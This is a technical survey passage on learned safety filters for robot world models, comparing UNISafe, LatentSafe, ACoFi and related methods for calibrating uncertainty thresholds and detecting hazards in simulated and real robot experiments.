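Adding the uncertainty margin raised the success rate in every setting, though by only one trial in the photorealistic car park. Without the constraint check, the truck parked successfully in 58 trials, broke a safety limit in 33 and failed safely in 5. With the check and the margin, it parked successfully in 79, broke no limits and failed safely in 17. Successes rose by 21, but safe failures also rose by 12. This is a good trade-off when a violation means a collision, but it could be a poor one if the limit only prevents scuffed paint.

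How well a ceiling on uncertainty works depends on whether uncertainty is higher just before constraint violations than in harmless unfamiliar states. *Towards Safe World Models* recommends comparing the two. If they have the same distribution, any ceiling that stops a given share of violations will also stop the same share of harmless plans that enter unfamiliar states.

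## Safety filters with a calibrated uncertainty threshold

Seo and colleagues developed UNISafe, a safety filter that sets a numerical limit on uncertainty and provides a fallback action for when a plan exceeds it. The filter does not change the planning objective. It checks each action just before the robot carries it out, then either allows it or replaces it with the fallback action. The action can come from a planner, a trained policy or a person operating the robot remotely.

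### Remembering the worst moment ahead

UNISafe extends an earlier filter, LatentSafe, which Kensuke Nakamura, Lasse Peters and Andrea Bajcsy introduced in *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis* (2025). LatentSafe requires a trained world model and recordings in which every moment is labeled safe or failed. A classifier $\ell(z)$ learns from these labels to give failed latent states a negative number and other states a positive one.

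A classifier alone is not enough, because a failure can become unavoidable before it happens. The warehouse robot that needs 0.34 metres to stop on dry concrete has not hit anything when it is 0.2 metres from a wall, but it will. The filter therefore also learns a value function, using a technique from control theory called Hamilton–Jacobi reachability analysis:

$$V(z) = \min\Big\{\ell(z),\ \max_a V(z')\Big\},$$

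where $z'$ is the predicted next latent state. An ordinary value function adds up rewards, so later successes can make up for one bad moment. Here the minimum preserves the worst moment. If the classifier's outputs along the best available path are 0.8, 0.5, −0.2 and 0.6, they add up to 1.7, but the value is −0.2. A negative value means that, according to the model, no sequence of actions avoids failure.

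Training uses a discounted version, $(1-\gamma)\,\ell(z) + \gamma \min\{\ell(z), \max_a V(z')\}$, which is easier to solve by reinforcement learning. If $\ell(z)$ is 1 and the best next value is −0.2, then $\gamma = 0.85$ gives −0.02 and $\gamma = 0.9999$ gives −0.20. For robot arms, Seo and colleagues raise $\gamma$ from 0.85 to 0.9999 during training, so that distant failures gradually count in full. Training takes place entirely in imagined rollouts of at most 20 or 30 steps and also produces the fallback policy, which chooses the action with the highest value. At run time, the filter predicts the result of the proposed action and allows it if $V(z')$ is above a small margin $\delta$.

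LatentSafe learns to avoid one set of failures. *AnySafe* (2025) describes a variant trained with many images as examples of what to avoid, so a user can choose the constraint later by supplying an image.

### A car that jumps to safety

Since the value function and the fallback policy learn from imagined rollouts, they inherit the world model's mistakes. Seo and colleagues demonstrate this with a simulated car that moves at constant speed and can only steer. It must avoid a circle and a rectangle, but it never enters the rectangle in the training recordings. When the world model imagines the car driving into the rectangle, the car disappears and reappears in a safe place. The classifier correctly labels the new place safe, so the value function learns that driving into the rectangle is harmless.

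The jump resembles the drift towards familiar states in Dreamer's long rollouts, but it takes only one step. An uncertainty estimate based only on the state after the jump would be low. The combination of state and action that led there is unfamiliar, so UNISafe measures the uncertainty of that combination.

### Uncertainty as a second kind of failure

UNISafe adds an uncertainty value $u$ to each latent state. It sets $u_{t+1} = D(z_t, a_t)$, where $D$ is the Jensen–Rényi divergence of a separate ensemble of five latent predictors (ten for the car). It then replaces the classifier's output with a combined margin:

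$$\tilde\ell(z, u) = \min\big\{\ell(z),\ \kappa(\epsilon - u)\big\}, \qquad \kappa > 0.$$

With $\epsilon = 1$ and $\kappa = 1$, a state with a classifier score of 0.6 that the model predicted with an uncertainty of 1.3 has a margin of −0.3, so it counts as a failure, just like a collision. No task reward can outweigh this failure, because the filter can override any action.

The value function keeps the lowest margin along the rollout, so an uncertain jump still affects the value even if later steps have low uncertainty. But like a running maximum, it can't detect an unreliable rollout if disagreement stays low at every step.

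In practice, the value network learns from margins that include $u$ but does not take $u$ as an input. The filter rejects a proposed action if the action's disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$ or the value of the next state is too low. Seo and colleagues also describe a halting rule, under which the robot stops and asks for human help if the fallback action's disagreement exceeds $\epsilon$. In a test with wooden blocks, the robot kept working when the target block changed colour but halted when the scene looked very different from the training images.

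### Calibrating the threshold

Seo and colleagues choose $\epsilon$ by conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets a threshold from held-out examples. The steps of one trajectory depend on each other, so 99 trajectories of 100 steps are not 9,900 independent examples. The method therefore gives each trajectory a single score. With a step-level allowance of 5%, the score is the level of $u$ that 95% of the trajectory's steps stay below, which keeps a few noisy values from determining the threshold. For $N$ trajectories and an error rate $\alpha$, the threshold is the score with rank

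$$\big\lceil (1-\alpha)(N+1) \big\rceil$$

in ascending order.

With 99 calibration trajectories and an error rate of 5%, this is the 95th smallest score. If a new trajectory comes from the same source as the others, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It exceeds the threshold only in places 96 to 100, so the probability is 5%. The guarantee for familiar trajectories is therefore

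$$P\big(\text{at least 95\% of steps have } u \le \epsilon\big) \ge 95\%.$$

This probability is an average over possible calibration sets, and a small set can be unrepresentative. For the wooden-block tower, Seo and colleagues had only 30 calibration trajectories and set both allowances to 10%. For nine in ten calibration sets of that size, the true share of familiar trajectories that pass would lie between about 81% and 97%.

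The guarantee limits false alarms on familiar data but does not cover the detection of unfamiliar hazards, because the calibration data contain none. For example, in a fully collapsed model whose ensemble members always agree, every uncertainty score is zero and so is the threshold. No score ever exceeds the threshold, so the filter satisfies the guarantee but never detects anything.

### Results with the simulated car

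Because the car's true dynamics are known, Seo and colleagues could calculate exactly which states are safe and compare them with the learned value function. In one experiment, the car had to stay within a corridor, and they trained the world model on 1,000 safe trajectories that never left it. The table compares several ways to measure uncertainty, each with its own calibrated threshold. Balanced accuracy is the average of the first two columns.

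| Uncertainty measure | Safe states recognised | Unsafe states recognised | Balanced accuracy | Rollouts that stayed safe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 96.7% |
| Variance of ensemble means | 0.88 | 0.97 | 0.93 | 93.8% |
| Ensemble inside the world model | 0.85 | 0.98 | 0.91 | 92.5% |
| Largest predicted noise | 0.78 | 0.88 | 0.83 | 79.0% |
| Density of states and actions | 0.98 | 0.87 | 0.92 | 76.9% |
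| Density of latent states alone | 0.99 | 0.56 | 0.77 | 64.0% |

In the last row, a density model that ignores the action missed 44% of the unsafe states, which fits the example of the jumping car. Seo and colleagues attribute the small difference between the first two rows to the car's simple, nearly noise-free world.

The threshold mattered more than the choice between those two measures. Raising it by 0.3 reduced the share of unsafe states that the filter recognised from 95% to 43%, and lowering it by 0.3 reduced balanced accuracy to 0.90. The calibrated threshold worked well here, but the guarantee would also have held at the higher one, since raising the threshold produces even fewer false alarms.

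In a second experiment, the car had to avoid a circular obstacle. The training data were 1,000 cautious trajectories and 50 random ones, so the model had learned little about the area near the obstacle. LatentSafe classified 30% of unsafe states as safe, and UNISafe 5%. From 181 difficult starting states, in which the car pointed towards the obstacle, LatentSafe's fallback policy kept the car safe 63% of the time and UNISafe's 82%. From all starting states, the rates were 98% for LatentSafe and 97% for UNISafe, so the benefit was confined to the difficult cases. States outside the mapped area were safe but unfamiliar to the model, so the researchers used the car's true position to switch off the uncertainty penalty there. A robot with only a camera would not have its true position.

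The benefit also depended on the number of random trajectories in the data. With none, LatentSafe's balanced accuracy was 0.50, no better than chance, and UNISafe's was 0.84. With 500, both reached 0.97.

### Plucking blocks and playing Jenga

In the next, harder task, a simulated robot arm had to pull the middle block out of a stack of three and leave the top block resting on the bottom one. Seo and colleagues trained the world model on 3,000 recordings of a Dreamer policy attempting the task, then tested each filter on that policy from 1,000 random starts.

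| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished | Actions replaced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.58 | 0.41 | 0.01 | 0% |
| LatentSafe | 0.68 | 0.30 | 0.01 | 7% |
| Trained on successes only | 0.71 | 0.28 | 0.01 | 14% |
| UNISafe, Jensen–Rényi divergence | 0.72 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 38% |
| UNISafe, variance of ensemble means | 0.54 | 0.18 | 0.28 | 51% |
| UNISafe, largest predicted noise | 0.64 | 0.25 | 0.11 | 39% |
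| UNISafe, density | 0.66 | 0.24 | 0.10 | 28% |

Seo and colleagues write that UNISafe had the lowest failure rate, but the version they recommend, which uses the Jensen–Rényi divergence, failed slightly more often than the version with plain ensemble variance. With 1,000 runs each, the 0.02 difference in failure rate could easily be chance, but the difference in unfinished runs is much too large to be. The evidence therefore supports using the divergence to finish more tasks at about the same failure rate.

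One run in five still failed with the recommended filter, although the calibration used an error rate of 5%. That error rate doesn't limit how many runs fail or how often the filter intervenes, and the filter replaced 38% of actions. The filter acts on predicted failures, and its interventions can lead the robot into situations that the calibration recordings don't contain.

UNISafe also helped a diffusion policy trained to imitate 200 safe demonstrations. The failure rate fell from 0.44 to 0.15, but the share of unfinished runs rose from 0.04 to 0.28. LatentSafe raised this policy's failure rate to 0.51, so a filter that ignores uncertainty can be worse than none. When the researchers varied the blocks' size, weight and friction, the Dreamer policy's failure rate was 0.52 without a filter, 0.49 with LatentSafe and 0.22 with UNISafe.

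Seo and colleagues also trained a policy with LOMPO, using the Jensen–Rényi divergence as a penalty on the reward. The policy failed in 63% of runs, and adding the UNISafe filter reduced this to 26%. They tried only one penalty weight, so a better-tuned penalty might have prevented more failures.

The hardware test used Jenga, a game in which players pull blocks from a wooden tower without knocking it over. The world model learned from 720 recordings, 90 of which ended in failure. The researchers replayed the actions from 50 attempts that had collapsed the tower, with a filter checking each action. The tower still collapsed in 8% of replays with UNISafe and 82% with LatentSafe, even though LatentSafe had a stricter margin ($\delta = 0.2$ instead of 0.05) to compensate for its inflated values. The test shows that UNISafe can interrupt bad action sequences. Because it replayed only failed attempts,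 it doesn't show how often UNISafe would interrupt good ones or whether the robot would then complete the task. The arrangement of the blocks also stayed the same throughout.

Seo and colleagues calibrate only the detection of unfamiliar transitions and do not claim that the complete system is safe. The value function and fallback policy are approximations learned from an imperfect model. They assume that the robot starts in a familiar, safe state and meets no unknown disturbances or visual distractions. The researchers note that the world model can still mispredict a familiar transition, and that an ensemble separate from the world model may not reflect the world model's uncertainty.

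### Tests by another group

In *When World Models Lie*, John Cao and Somil Bansal compared UNISafe with their own filter. Their first test used a similar simulated car, which moved 1.5 times as fast in a slippery zone as it had in training. UNISafe's uncertainty score was no higher inside the zone than outside it, and stayed below the threshold until the car hit an obstacle. The car's positions, headings and steering commands were all familiar from training, and only the resulting motion was different. The ensemble members had all learned the old motion, so their predictions still agreed. Cao and Bansal's filter, which responds to the gap between predicted and observed latent states, steered the car away in time.

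In their second test, a simulated arm had to put a globe on a shelf without knocking over a vase. They disturbed the world model by changing the length of its time steps or giving it delayed images. UNISafe had the fewest failures under these disturbances, but it left many runs unfinished. It repeatedly classified states as unfamiliar, and the fallback policy took over until the robot stalled. Without the disturbances, Cao and Bansal's filter had the fewest failures.

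Cao and Bansal also ran 480 trials in which a real robot arm used a dustpan to throw a tomato into a bin. When they jerked the tomato out of the pan, UNISafe flagged the action as unfamiliar and prevented many failures. When the images were ten steps old (about two-thirds of a second), their own filter rescued twice as many runs as the best of the others. In the example they show, UNISafe's score stayed below its threshold.

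These tests confirm that an ensemble can agree while the model is wrong, but they favor the new filter because changed time steps and delayed images create a mismatch between predictions and observations, which is what that filter measures. UNISafe, however, can reject the violent throw before any mismatch appears.

### Thresholds that adapt during operation

UNISafe's threshold stays fixed after calibration. Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, adjust the filter while the robot is working. Their method, ACoFi, uses no ensemble. After each action, it compares the predicted safety value with a corrected value based on the next observation. It records how far the prediction was too optimistic, and uses past errors to set a safety margin for the next action. The margin depends on a number $\alpha_t$, which changes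 after every step:

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \text{err}_t).$$

Here $\text{err}_t$ is 1 if the optimism exceeded the margin (a miss) and 0 otherwise, and a lower $\alpha_t$ gives a wider margin. With a target $\alpha$ of 0.2 and $\lambda = 0.05$, each miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04 and each step without a miss raises it by 0.01, so the changes cancel when one step in five is a miss. If $\alpha_t$ starts at the target, the miss rate over $T$ steps differs from 20% by at most $17/T$, or 1.7 percentage points after 1,000 steps.

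Unlike UNISafe's calibration, this guarantee doesn't require new trajectories to resemble old ones. But a miss is an error in the filter's own estimate, not a collision. If the value function and its correction come from the same faulty world model, they can agree and both be wrong. Cao and Bansal found that ACoFi's error score stayed at zero for several steps in the slippery zone, and the car crashed.

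Huriot and colleagues tested ACoFi on a simulated car that had to reach goals among obstacles. In runs of 1,000 steps, the learned safety value was too low on 140 steps with a fixed threshold and 36 with ACoFi at the 20% target. The car reached about 1.2 goals per run with either filter, compared with 5.9 without one, so most of the drop came from filtering itself rather than from the adaptive margin. They argue that UNISafe can be too conservative because it keeps robots out of unfamiliar regions that may be harmless. The stalled arm in Cao and Bansal's test is consistent with this, but Huriot and colleagues did not compare ACoFi with UNISafe.

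### When the hazard is only partly observable

A filter also needs observations that show the hazard. *How Well Do Latent World Models Understand Partially Observable Safety Constraints?* (Kim, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) tested this with a robot holding a pan of wax on a hotplate. The robot had to lift the pan before the wax passed 72°C. A filter that used colour and infrared images lifted it in all 20 trials, but one that used only colour images failed in 85% of them.

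To diagnose the problem, they measured how much of the uncertainty about the safety label an observation removes. Colour images removed about 22% and infrared images 80%. The gap in plain accuracy was much smaller, at 87% and 97%, because the wax was at a safe temperature most of the time.

They then trained a world model that received only colour images but had to reconstruct the infrared ones as well. Its filter lifted the pan in all 20 trials. The latent state still contained little information about the current temperature (15% on the same measure), and the filter intervened earlier and at more variable temperatures than the one with an infrared camera. The model seems to have learned from the extra training that lifting the pan reduces the danger, which is enough to choose the right fallback action but not to time it well.

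In their other experiment, a robot tilted an opaque bottle that was either empty or full of rice. A camera shows a spill once it happens but can't show beforehand whether the bottle is full. More than half the time, the camera-only model put the probability of a spill below 20% just before an action that caused one. A model that also had a touch sensor made this mistake once in 50 trials.

An ensemble might not help here. The bottle was empty in half of the training trajectories, so its members could all learn the same mixture of outcomes and agree. This uncertainty is aleatoric for a model with only a camera, and UNISafe's threshold is designed to ignore aleatoric uncertainty. Seo and colleagues acknowledge that their method doesn't account for it and suggest planning for worse outcomes as future work.

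Kim and colleagues instead used conformal prediction to limit missed hazards. They calibrated the filter on 50 recorded spills, choosing a threshold on the predicted probability of failure that would let through about 12% of dangerous pours. This threshold was 0.02 for the camera-only model and 0.24 for the model with touch. Both filters then let the robot spill in 14% of 50 trials with a full bottle, close to the target. With an empty bottle, the camera-only filter allowed 18% of the harmless pours and the filter with touch allowed 60%. In these trials, having less information made the filter block more harmless pours but did not make it miss more spills. Unlike UNISafe's calibration, this one requires examples of the hazard.

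### When the encoder drops a visible hazard

A bound on missed hazards applies to the average over all hazards, so it can hide a high miss rate for some of them. Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026), in *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, showed this with a ball that a planner steers through a maze. A randomly placed block appears in the camera image but not in the sensor readings of the ball's position and speed. They built 600 pairs of scenes that differ only in the block's position, so the same action is safe in one scene and causes a collision in the other.

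They compared three filters, all calibrated to miss about 2% of hazards. The first used the planner's own latent state. The second used the latent state of a world model that was also trained to predict the safety labels. The third used a separate encoder trained only on those labels. The last column gives the share of episodes with a reachable goal in which the planner reached that goal.

| Latent state used by the filter | All hazards missed | Block hazards missed | Scene pairs told apart | Safe actions refused | Goals reached |
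|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planner's own | 1.8% | 15.3% | 0% | 30.2% | 39% |
| Trained jointly with safety labels | 2.1% | 11.6% | 10% | 31.8% | 32% |
| Separate safety encoder | 2.1% | 2.9% | 86% | 16.1% | 72% |

The planner's encoder had left out the block, so the first filter made the same decision in both scenes of every pair, refusing the action in 484 pairs and accepting it in 116. The filter met the overall target because most hazards were walls, which it could locate from the ball's position.

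Mootz and colleagues also explain why a poor latent state makes a filter refuse so many actions. They divide the latent states and actions into cells of similar examples. If a cell contains nine safe actions and one hazard, a filter that makes one decision per cell can avoid the hazard only by refusing all ten. They call the share of safe actions that fall in these mixed cells the overlap, and prove that such a filter must refuse at least that share of safe actions to avoid every recorded hazard. The overlap was 96–97% for the planner's latent state and 44–46% for the separate encoder's. The filters in the table refused less because they can distinguish examples within a cell.

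With the separate encoder, the planner reached as many goals as it did with no filter, while wall collisions fell from 37% of episodes to 6% and block collisions from 11% to 1%. The results come from one simulated maze, and the calibration covers the random actions in the recordings, not the actions a planner chooses. Mootz and colleagues did not test UNISafe, but an ensemble on the planner's latent state would have the same limit as the first filter, because both scenes in each pair have almost the same latent state.

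A separate encoder can recover details that the planner's encoder dropped, but not details that the sensors never recorded. A colour camera, for example, does not record the temperature of the wax. The separate encoder also needs labelled examples of the hazard. If no robot in the training data had slipped on oil, a safety encoder would be no more likely than the planner's encoder to distinguish an oily floor from a stained one.
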